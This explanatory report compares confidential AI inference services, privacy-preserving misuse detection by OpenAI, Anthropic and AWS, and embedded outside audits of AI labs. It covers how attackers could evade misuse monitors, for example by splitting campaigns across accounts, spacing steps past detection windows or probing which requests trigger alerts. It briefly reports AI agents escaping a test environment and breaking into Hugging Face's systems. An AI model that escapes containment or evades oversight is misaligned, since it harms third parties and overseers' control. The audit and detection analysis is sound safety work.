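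OpenAI's version is the newest. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Altman announced a pilot with a small group of business customers on 25 November. OpenAI had presented the plan at its developer conference in September and is still adding suitable hardware, with no date for a general release. Its product page lists Private Inference as an alpha, an early test version, and gives no price, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (凤凰网, 2026). A job advertisement for OpenAI's private computing team also describes work on ChatGPT and future consumer devices, aimed at keeping users' data private "even from OpenAI".

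| Service | What outsiders can examine | What misuse detection remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The software of every production release | Checks on a request while the server handles it. The server keeps nothing afterwards to compare with later requests. |
| Meta's Private Processing and Incognito Chat | Programs and lists of withdrawn versions, but not models or system prompts | Classifiers can examine the current conversation. Meta can't see their results. |
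| Confer | Source code, which others can rebuild to compare the hash | Checks inside the attested software, plus ordinary account information |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Whatever the customer needs to follow its data through the system | A classifier could run inside the TEE and report out, in a way the customer could audit |
| OpenAI's Private Inference, with Private Safety Processing | Proof of which software is running in the TEE | Automated checks across related requests, with a short signal to OpenAI |

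Meta has gone unusually far in preventing itself from learning about misuse. Its staff cannot even see how much traffic goes to a classifier, because the amount could hint at the result. A classifier could block the service's answer to a dangerous request, but it could not alert anyone. It can read earlier messages in the current conversation, since the app sends the history with every request, but it cannot read other conversations or accounts.

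Meta also makes it hard to find out who sent a request, to stop an attacker from singling out one user. The app uses an anonymous credential to prove that it is genuine, and it sets up the connection through another company's relay, which hides the user's network address. Some features then send traffic directly to the chosen server, which may expose the address to Meta. Hiding the sender would also make it harder for an investigator to connect ten suspicious requests to one person.

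This may be a reasonable choice for message summaries, which offer little help to a criminal, but it is harder to justify for a capable chat assistant. In Incognito Chat, a person could ask for help with a crime in ten separate conversations, and a classifier would judge each one alone. The danger depends on the model's abilities, so a company that puts a stronger model behind the same protections should reconsider them.

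OpenAI has chosen differently because its business customers have named accounts that it may need to restrict. It pairs Private Inference with its safety-signal system, so the hardware protects the content while software still reports suspected misuse. If OpenAI's exception for suspected child abuse images applies to Private Inference, the attested software must have a mechanism for releasing those images to staff, and customers should be able to find that mechanism among the permitted outputs.

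The comparison shows that how much a provider can detect depends on the software running inside the TEE. The same hardware can support software that sends the provider signals, as OpenAI's does, or sends none, as Meta's does. Attestation could also show an outside auditor which model answered a set of test questions.

In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the model's owner may want protection too. A company can use a TEE to run its model on someone else's computers without revealing the weights. The customer wants to follow its data through the software, but the owner wants to hide how the model works. Both can get most of what they want if the owner publishes the programs around the model and only a hash of the weights. The customer then knows that the model has not changed since the last audit, but not what it learned in training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if customers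 can't audit the flow of data at all, they have to trust the model's owner as well as the host.

### What the protection costs

Encrypting and decrypting data takes time, especially when the data moves between the main processor and the GPU. If a poorly configured setup doubled the running time, a provider would need twice as many machines to do the same work.

Measured losses have been much smaller than that. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that the protection usually reduced speed by less than 7% for typical language-model queries. The loss was almost zero for the largest models and longest texts, which spend more of their time on calculation inside the GPU and so are less affected by the transfers. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured a loss of 4% to 8% on the same type of GPU, and the loss again shrank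 as the workload grew.

Those tests used single GPUs, whereas the strongest models run across many GPUs that constantly exchange data. NVIDIA says its newer Blackwell chips, which can encrypt the links between GPUs, run at nearly the same speed with protection on or off. Because this is the manufacturer's own claim, a provider should test it on the model it plans to run before promising customers a price.

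Some of the extra computation comes from deleting data. AI services often save the intermediate results of a conversation to avoid processing it again at the next turn. Meta turns this off between requests. If each turn adds 500 tokens (pieces of words), a ten-turn conversation contains 5,000 tokens, but a service that starts afresh every time processes 500 at the first turn, 1,000 at the second and so on, for a total of 27,500, or 5.5 times as many. Encryption can add further computation. A provider could reduce the repeated processing by keeping the saved results inside the TEE for the length of a conversation, but it would then hold private data for longer.

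The hospital would hardly notice a 7% loss of speed when sorting referral letters, and it might pay somewhat more for the privacy. Free consumer services can less easily absorb the extra cost, so their users, who have the least power to negotiate, may be the last to get the protection.

### How far to trust the hardware

Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken some of the guarantees TEEs are meant to provide. Intel and AMD have replied that these products are not designed to prevent attacks that require physical access. AMD also excludes some attacks that infer secrets from a processor's behaviour, and leaves software makers to guard against them.

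Meta acknowledges that on the generation of NVIDIA GPUs it uses, neither the GPU's memory nor the links between GPUs are encrypted. It relies on the difficulty of intercepting such fast connections and on the physical security of its data centres, and it is considering newer chips that encrypt the links. It also monitors its servers for signs of tampering. Its anonymous routing helps too, because an insider who compromised one machine could not steer a chosen person's messages to it. Meta does not try to defend against a hardware supplier that takes part in an attack.

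A hospital worried about a criminal on the other side of the world can accept the manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks. The exclusion matters more to a hospital that wants a TEE because it distrusts the host, since the host has the machines in its own building. Even so, the host would have to tamper with equipment, perhaps with several employees' knowledge, whereas on an ordinary server one administrator might copy the data in a few minutes. A TEE therefore protects well against curious or careless staff, but less well against a determined company or government that controls the building.

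Users depend less on any one company when different companies control different parts of the system. In Meta's system, AMD vouches for the processor, Cloudflare keeps the log, and Meta runs the servers. Apple designs the chips, writes the server software and makes the device that checks them, so its users depend more on one company. Cloud companies can also combine roles. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the host must guarantee that nobody has stolen the hardware's signing keys, and that outsiders find it hard to verify limits on what a host's staff can do. AWS had a third party examine the limits on its staff, which gives customers more evidence than a promise from AWS would.

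### Whether this is end-to-end encryption

End-to-end encryption normally means that only the people in a conversation can read it, and that the company carrying the messages has no key. Confer applies the term to its AI chats. Meta is more careful, saying that data travels encrypted end to end between the user's device and the TEE. It wants to preserve the same level of privacy but acknowledges that the technology is different. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay from December 2025, accepts that such services have benefits but argues that they don't offer the same guarantee. Users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, the companies that run the network and the systems that monitor for abuse.

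The disagreement is partly about what counts as an end. When someone writes to an AI assistant, the assistant is the intended recipient, so a channel that stops inside its TEE reaches the other end. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use this comparison when they describe a channel that only the customer and the model can read. The comparison fits less well when a WhatsApp user asks for a summary of a group chat, because the other members wrote to people, one of whom has passed their words to a server. WhatsApp has a setting that can keep a chat's messages out of AI features, but members who don't know about it haven't chosen whether to allow this use.

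Even in a private chat with an assistant, it matters who owns the endpoint. A friend's phone belongs to the friend, while the software in the TEE belongs to a company that can replace it. The critics therefore have the better argument about the name, although the services can still be far more private than ordinary AI chat.

The name "end-to-end encrypted" also affects consent. Even when the encryption works as advertised, a classifier inside the TEE could read every word and send signals to the provider. A hospital manager who sees the name may assume that nobody is checking the conversations for misuse. A provider asking for consent should say what software reads the conversations, what information leaves the TEE, and who can change either.

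## Detecting misuse when the provider's staff cannot read the content

Software that checks conversations privately is useful only if someone learns the result and can act on it. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which both grew out of the 2026 dispute over data retention, send their results to different people. Under a third arrangement, on Amazon's cloud, Amazon's staff can read conversations but the model's maker cannot.

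### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what Private Safety Processing (PSP) should catch. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they may show an attempted cyberattack (The Next Web, *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*).

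On 22 September 2026, OpenAI began introducing PSP in phases for customers whose own software calls its models. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective, describes the process. A hospital, for example, first provides storage in its own Amazon or Microsoft cloud account. The model answers requests as usual. When a safety classifier refers an exchange for closer examination, or a sampling policy selects one, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the hospital's storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the hospital must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where the record is, but no copy.

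Automated systems then look for patterns across related exchanges. If they find one, the hospital receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity. OpenAI can restrict the account based on that signal, but its staff can't open the conversation. The hospital investigates using its own records and may share some of them to appeal the restriction.

Because PSP stores only selected exchanges, it may not have every exchange needed to show a pattern. Suppose Houze's two conversations consist of one exchange each, neither looks suspicious enough for the classifier to refer it, and the policy samples 1% of exchanges at random. The chance that the system stores both is 1 in 10,000. OpenAI could raise that chance by having the classifier refer more borderline exchanges, but the hospital would hold more records of its patients' affairs.

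The hospital can also turn on customer-managed keys, so that OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record. In OpenAI's general key-management service, one key encrypts the content, and a master key in the customer's own key system protects the first. The monitoring software must therefore use the customer's system each time it decrypts something new.

A second version of PSP, called Private Retention (formerly "Eyes Off"), stores the records on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI can require it for particular models by giving a customer written notice. Staff don't review the encrypted records unless the law requires it. When OpenAI previewed storage on its own machines in August, it promised that customers would control the keys. A hospital moved to Private Retention should confirm that it controls the keys, because OpenAI can make exceptions to its rule against reading the records only if it holds a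 key.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Under EFS, the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, using its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them and decide what to do.

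Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a hospital whose supplier "uses EFS" should ask which of them the supplier has turned on. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage and for each read, write or transfer of the data.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the length of the rolling window. If it is 30 days, an attacker could leave 31 days between the steps of an attack so that no two steps fall in the same window. Five steps would take about four months. Most thieves would find that too slow, since the hospital may change the stolen password in the meantime, but a government's spies might accept the delay.

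Before Anthropic announced EFS, Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Anthropic's announcement of EFS does not describe a separate signal to Anthropic like the one OpenAI receives, so EFS appears to leave the alert to the customer as well.

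### Review by the host on Amazon Bedrock

Customers who use Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 through Amazon Bedrock must choose the "aws_review" setting unless they have an exemption. AWS then keeps their prompts and responses within its own systems for up to 30 days, and its staff may review any of them, not only those from flagged requests. AWS does not share the content with Anthropic.

A customer can limit the setting to one project. The customer should also check where AWS stores the records. If the customer lets AWS process requests in other regions, AWS keeps the text in the region that handled the request, which may be in another country.

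Host review gives the hospital less privacy than the other two systems do, since people outside the hospital can read its conversations. In return, the investigator has the full text and doesn't work for the customer. But AWS may know less than Anthropic about how people misuse Claude, and it can't see what the same attacker does on Anthropic's own service.

| | Private Safety Processing, with customer storage | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | Host review on Bedrock |
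|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | The customer's cloud account | The customer's cloud account | AWS's systems |
| Who can decrypt it | With customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone is not enough | The customer controls the keys | AWS |
| What software reads it | OpenAI's classifiers and pattern detection | Anthropic's pattern detection | AWS's abuse detection |
| What signal leaves, and who sees it | OpenAI sees category and severity. The customer sees the full alert. | The customer sees the flag and the conversations behind it | AWS sees the content itself and does not pass it to Anthropic |
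| Who reviews a flag | The customer. OpenAI decides whether to restrict the account. | The customer | AWS staff |
| What happens on appeal | The customer may choose to share records with OpenAI | The announcement sets out no procedure | AWS's retention rules set out no procedure |

Tetali, of OpenAI, lists appeals among the challenges these designs still face. A customer can sometimes appeal without revealing a conversation. For example, if the hospital's security team had planned a test on the night of the alarm, a signed schedule and a list of the accounts involved might be enough.

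### What stays private

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article published when both systems were still plans, objects that "our employees can't see it" differs from "our systems can't see it". To scan a conversation, software that the provider wrote has to decrypt and read it, even if the conversation is in the customer's storage. The arrangement protects the customer from curious staff and from the provider holding a large archive, but the customer still has to trust the software, or obtain proof of which software is running and have someone examine that software. Gogia thinks verifying such a system is harder than building it.

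Even an accurate signal reveals information about the customer. If a drug company sets off several signals for biological research, the provider may guess that the company has started a new project. A series of signals about stolen credentials could reveal a security breach at a bank before the bank has told its shareholders. A provider should therefore restrict who can see the signals and delete them on a schedule, as it would with the conversations.

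The clerk may be worse off under EFS or PSP, because the person reading a flagged conversation works for the clerk's employer instead of being a stranger at Anthropic. The employer can discipline the clerk for something unrelated to the alert. Convective adds that the customer may now hold 30 days of records that its own access rules must cover. The hospital could reduce the risk by having its privacy officer read flagged conversations, with the clerk's name hidden until there is evidence of misuse, and by barring managers from using the records to discipline staff over minor matters.

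These systems therefore protect the hospital's privacy from the provider's staff much better than they protect the clerk's privacy from the hospital. Patients gain if fewer organisations hold their details, but they still depend on the hospital to protect the records.

OpenAI's staff still review images that a classifier suspects of showing child sexual abuse, whichever version of PSP a customer uses. If a children's hospital uploads photographs of injuries, the classifier could flag one by mistake, and OpenAI's staff could then see a patient's picture. The hospital should know this before it agrees to a service in the belief that nobody outside will see its files.

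### False alarms and who should check them

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider's software checks 10 million sessions in a month, of which 100 are malicious. It flags 90% of the malicious sessions and 0.1% of the rest. That makes 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags is correct. If each flag takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes about 840 hours, or a month of full-time work for five people.

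A second automated check can reduce the reviewers' work. If it clears 99% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the true ones, people have to examine about 180 flags, which takes 15 hours. But the system then finds only 81 of the 100 malicious sessions. A provider might accept missing those extra cases for fraud but not for biological weapons, where one missed case could matter more than hundreds of hours of work.

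A provider should not suspend an account because of one ordinary signal. If every flag in the example came from a different account, the provider would suspend about 111 innocent customers for each guilty one. Waiting for repeated signals helps, but only partly, because some accounts set off false alarms repeatedly. For example, a company that tests other firms' defences will set off cybersecurity alerts every day for legitimate reasons.

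Someone therefore has to look at the content, and the customer's staff are usually best placed to look first. They know whether the hospital had scheduled a test or a clerk was on duty, while OpenAI can't rule out a false alarm from only a category and a severity level. Dividing the work among many customers also makes it manageable. At the same rates, a hospital with 20,000 sessions a month would receive about 20 false flags, which would take 100 minutes to check. Help Net Security stresses that the customer has to staff this queue, and a small clinic may have nobody qualified to review the flags.

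Reviewers' boredom may be a greater danger than their workload. If malicious sessions were spread evenly among customers, the hospital would see about two true flags a year among 240 false ones. A reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time. To check whether reviewers are paying attention, the provider or the hospital's own auditors could add a few invented attacks to the queue, then tell the reviewers which ones they missed.

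The most severe flags need a second reader who does not report to the first. The second reader could come from another department in a large hospital, or from an outside firm that several small clinics jointly hire. The provider's staff could also fill the role if the customer agreed to show them the conversation.

These rates are invented, and the companies' announcements of PSP and EFS do not give real ones. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that neither company had then published an independent audit or its specific criteria for identifying a cyberattack. OpenAI (2026) gives more detail about a different tool, a classifier for child abuse images. This technical description, published on 16 November, covers tests in live use and discusses precision, the share of flags that are correct. Customers of PSP and EFS need the same kind of information, including how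 many flags other customers confirmed and how many planted attacks the software detected. Testing on planted attacks is important because confirmed flags give no information about the misuse that the software missed.

### A campaign split between customers

An attacker can avoid detection by spreading requests across several accounts. Suppose an attacker has stolen eight customers' passwords and sends 50 suspicious requests from each account. Software that raises an alert at 100 suspicious requests per customer would raise none, although the same 400 requests from one account would have triggered an alert at the 100th.

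Lowering the threshold to 50 would catch this campaign, but the thief could respond by spreading the requests across nine customers, at about 44 each. The lower threshold would also cause more false alarms about customers with an innocent interest in security.

Adding up the customers' totals does not help much either. If 1,000 customers each make 50 innocent requests of the same kind, the total is 50,000, and the thief's 400 raise it by less than 1%, which a busy week could also do. To find the campaign, the software needs a more specific link between the requests, such as the same piece of attack code or the same network address.

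Customers' systems could share this link without sharing whole conversations. Each system would send the provider a hash of any unusual code in a suspicious request. A hash is a short fingerprint used to identify software. If eight customers sent the same hash, the provider would count 400 requests across them. It could then warn all eight, without naming the others, that someone may have stolen their passwords.

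Sharing a hash can reveal the original data if that data is easy to guess. A provider that receives the hash of a ten-digit patient number can compute the hash of every possible number and look for a match. A computer that tests a billion numbers a second would get through all 10 billion in ten seconds. Customers should therefore share hashes only of long, unpredictable material that contains no personal details. Comparing the hashes inside isolated hardware would also help, because the provider's staff would see only matches.

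A match between customers' content can itself reveal confidential information. If a bank and a law firm both submit the same rare document, the provider may learn that they are working on an unannounced deal. A rule could require matches from at least five customers before the system alerts anyone. That would hide most business relationships, but it would miss campaigns that use four or fewer stolen accounts.

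Hashes also fail when the thief rewrites the code, since even a small change produces a different hash. Software can instead compare the meaning of two requests, but then it has to share a description of what they are about. A system that recognises more kinds of disguise also has to reveal more about ordinary requests.

OpenAI and Anthropic both cite activity spread across accounts as a reason for their new systems. One customer may have many accounts, however, and neither company explains in its announcement whether the software compares different customers' data. A bank might agree to monitoring across its own departments but object to having its records compared with a competitor's. The provider should ask for separate permission for each.

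### When the customer is the suspect

Sending flags to the customer works well if an outsider has stolen the customer's password, but badly if the person who receives the flag caused it, as the hospital's security chief might have.

Under PSP, the chief can't hide the alert completely, because OpenAI receives the category and severity and can restrict the account. Under EFS, Anthropic may know only what the customer chooses to tell it. The hospital can reduce the problem under either system by naming a second recipient, such as its privacy officer or head of internal audit, when it signs up. The provider should send severe alerts to both people, so that neither can dismiss an alert alone.

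A second recipient does not help if the whole organisation is dishonest or the customer is one person. The provider then has to act on the signal without a trustworthy explanation. It could ask for evidence that an outsider can check, such as a client's contract for a security test, and limit the account until it receives some. Host review is the strongest of the three arrangements here because AWS can read the conversation without the suspect's help.

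An attacker can also use detailed alerts to learn how to avoid detection. A dishonest customer could send 100 versions of a forbidden request, see which ones led to alerts, and use the rest. The provider could delay alerts or leave out which message caused them, but an honest customer whose password has been stolen needs that information immediately. The delay should therefore depend on the type of alert. The provider should send warnings about stolen passwords at once with full details, but an alert that suggests the customer itself is developing a weapon could go first to the second recipient, or wait until the provider has decided whether to restrict the account.

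A customer suspected of misuse may also control the evidence. If it owns the storage, it can delete records, and if it manages the keys, it can stop the provider's software from reading them. OpenAI's index would show that a deleted record ought to exist, but the text would be gone. Providers should allow continued access to the strongest models only while the monitoring software can read the records. A technical fault can look the same as obstruction, so a hospital should get a few hours to repair the connection before it loses the service.

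Eligibility checks at the start make dishonest organisations less common among both systems' customers, but they can't prevent an honest company from hiring a dishonest security chief later.

### Looking for patterns without looking at individuals

Providers can also study misuse across many users without examining individual cases. Clio, a tool that Anthropic described in 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details. It groups similar summaries, describes each group, and discards groups that are too small. Staff see the descriptions but not the conversations.

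Anthropic's Clio system can reveal misuse that nobody had thought to look for. Anthropic reported that Clio found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the company's rules. A classifier trained to find forbidden requests would probably have missed the network.

Clio relies partly on a model following instructions to leave out private details, so it can make mistakes. Urania, a method that Google researchers published in 2025, adds a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. It uses random noise when grouping conversations and extracting common keywords from each group, then gives a model only those keywords to summarize.

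Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result. In its simplest form, it requires that for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S).

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. Suppose ε is 1 and each record is one conversation. If a summary produced without the hospital's conversation had a 2% chance of mentioning attacks on patient-records systems, including the conversation could raise that chance to at most about 5.4%. Practical methods, including Urania, usually also allow a very small probability that the limit fails.

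The same guarantee makes the method useless for investigating the hospital's alarm. A summary that confirmed an attack in one conversation would reveal too much about that conversation to satisfy the guarantee. A summary also can't identify the thief, clear the clerk or support a decision to close the account.

A campaign is easier to detect because it involves many records. The guarantee for one conversation is much weaker for 400 similar ones, so they may well appear in a summary. Staff would learn that somebody was attacking patient-records systems and could train a classifier to recognise the pattern. Finding the accounts responsible would require that the individual records still exist and that someone has authority to examine them.

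## Admitting an outside auditor

When software flags the hospital's account, the people who check the flag work for the provider, the host or the hospital. Patients have to trust what those organisations report. An outside auditor could investigate on the patients' behalf, but unless a law prevents it, the company can refuse to admit the auditor or obstruct the work at almost every later step.

In September 2026, leading AI companies promised outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In this arrangement, called an embedded assessment, the outsiders work inside the company and use its internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four assessors: METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do; Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly work against their developers; Transluce,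 a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on scope, a secure workspace, disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

### Choosing the auditor

OpenAI chose the four organisations and can reject individual members of their staff. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, each person Transluce sends needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening makes sense for people who will handle unreleased models, but a company could also use it to keep out a persistent critic. The auditor should be free to publish how many people the company rejected and on which of the permitted grounds.

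Transluce accepts no payment for the work, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI therefore can't threaten to withhold a fee, but it still has some influence because the two organisations plan to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details.

Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its role resembles contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The article also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Because people also move between auditors and AI companies, OpenAI's rules include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally make someone wait before moving from one to the other.

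### Agreeing what to examine

A company can prevent an unwelcome finding by refusing to let an auditor ask the question that would lead to it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR carried out the only outside investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions fixed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the break-in.

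The November assessments are longer and cover more.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, saved versions from training, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Saved versions from that run, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records |
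| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |

METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). By early December, Apollo was complaining about the scope. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale, another safety group, thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite answer. Evidence from one part of training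 can reveal a problem, but it can't show that the rest was sound.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments. These would cover at least the monitoring of a company's internal agents, those agents' permissions and security controls, and whether models pursue the goals their developers intended. A six-week visit such as Transluce's can sample these things, but staff could change a monitor or a permission the week after it ends.

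### What evidence each claim needs

For years, most outside testers could only send a model queries and read its answers, which is known as black-box access. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes such testers working with early versions of its models before release, beginning with GPT-4. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should also have white-box access, which lets them examine the model's internal workings. The reason, as Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* summarises it, is that auditors can be more confident in a claim that a model is safe if they understand why it behaves as it does.

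Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model comes too late for some of the worst risks, which can arise while a company uses the model internally before release. Such tests also reveal little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

An auditor should therefore start from the claim and work back to the evidence. For the hospital's agent, the list might look like this.

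| Claim | Evidence the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| The agent rates men's and women's referral letters as equally urgent | Queries alone, if the auditor can send enough of them |
| The auditor is seeing the model's real answers | Internal activations, or proof from the hardware |
| The model does not lie to clerks | Answers and, preferably, activations |
| Last month the agent opened only the records it needed | Logs of its tool actions |
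| Training did not reward the model for hiding mistakes | Training data, saved versions and records of what earned rewards |
| The provider's staff read only flagged conversations | Access logs and interviews with staff |

The hospital or its provider can block the fourth check by withholding logs. Only the provider can supply the evidence for the last two.

### An experiment on access, data and computing power

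Goyal and colleagues measured how much each kind of resource helps an auditor. They represented the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained on examples with known answers. They varied the probe's access to the model's internals, the number of queries it could make, and its size, and ran each combination 64 times.

In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

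gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|.

If the hospital's agent marks 30% of women's letters and 24% of men's as urgent, the gap is 0.06. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. For all but the smaller probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's answers.

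A limit on queries can therefore block a fairness audit as effectively as refusing to show the model's internals. With 100 letters, half from each group, the standard error of the hospital's estimated gap would be about 0.09, so the auditor could not tell a gap of 0.06 from zero. With 10,000 letters, it would be about 0.009, and the auditor could detect the gap.

In the second task, the probe had to detect when a developer cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored it by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the final answer stayed at about 0.5, however many queries it had. On average, access to the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output added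 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, bringing it to about 0.69. Even a probe with full access therefore made many mistakes.

The third task was detecting lies by four downloadable language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters (learned numbers). Probes given 100 transcripts and one internal layer averaged 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 averaged by probes given 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the average rose to 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

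Those probes were trained on models instructed to lie about simple facts. When the researchers tested them on other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knew something dangerous, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes did no better than guessing for two models, and extra training data often made them slightly worse. An auditor who reports that a detector is 99% accurate should therefore specify which kinds of lie it was tested on.

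The figures are a poor guide to what a hospital's auditor would need, because the first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs and a cleverer auditor might do better with the same resources. They are more useful in negotiations, where a provider that won't reveal its whole model could offer the output of one layer and many queries. For some questions, the auditor would lose little by accepting.

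### Working on site and talking to staff

Transluce's staff work at OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices. They can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Altman promised access comparable to an employee's on 12 September, but Transluce states that its access is not comparable.

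OpenAI controls conversations with employees more tightly. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

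Pre-approval can prevent accidental leaks, but it also prevents an employee with an embarrassing story from telling Apollo without OpenAI finding out. Even when a conversation is approved, Apollo can publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation, though it is unrelated to hardware attestation. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo can say so.

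### The dismissals of October 2026

About six weeks before announcing the assessments, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports OpenAI's position that the three dismissed safety team members had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons in public, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Korbak, one of the three, said "Talking to METR was my job" and that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it had fired him over how he had communicated with METR.

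Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended themselves in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* says that the company was still writing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak followed them as they stood at the time. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she could open because she had once helped with recruiting. She says she had asked for the access to be removed, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information about a new model to the press.

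Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who discloses secrets, even to a trusted auditor. The letter expressed concern that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but that did not happen. Another concern was that auditors would get much narrower access. Critics say something close to this about the November assessments, though nothing shows that the dismissals caused any narrowing.

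Before an auditor arrives, employees need to know what they may tell the auditor. The company and the auditor could agree on a written list of permitted topics, name someone who can approve exceptions within a day, and promise that nobody will be punished for honest answers within the rules. Employees should also be able to reach the auditor without a manager knowing, perhaps through a board committee.

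### Showing an auditor real conversations

Transluce can read transcripts from OpenAI's training and evaluation runs. These transcripts help answer questions about a model, but an auditor who wants to know how the hospital's agent treats patients may need the hospital's own conversations, which the provider has no authority to share.

In Europe, the requirements for admitting an outside auditor depend on whom the auditor works for. If the auditor works on the provider's behalf and the provider is only the hospital's processor, the GDPR requires the hospital's written authorisation. The hospital may have given a general authorisation in its contract, but it must then have a chance to object to each new recipient. An auditor that decides independently what to look for is probably a controller and needs its own legal basis. Patients' consent is not usually the basis in either case, but the hospital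 must still respect medical secrecy.

The GDPR also requires the hospital's contract to oblige the provider to allow audits by the hospital or an auditor it appoints. Those audits concern how the provider handles the hospital's data, so the hospital could not use them to examine the model's weights or another customer's conversations.

Consumer chatbots have no hospital to ask. In the United States, a provider should get the user's own permission before handing over conversations.

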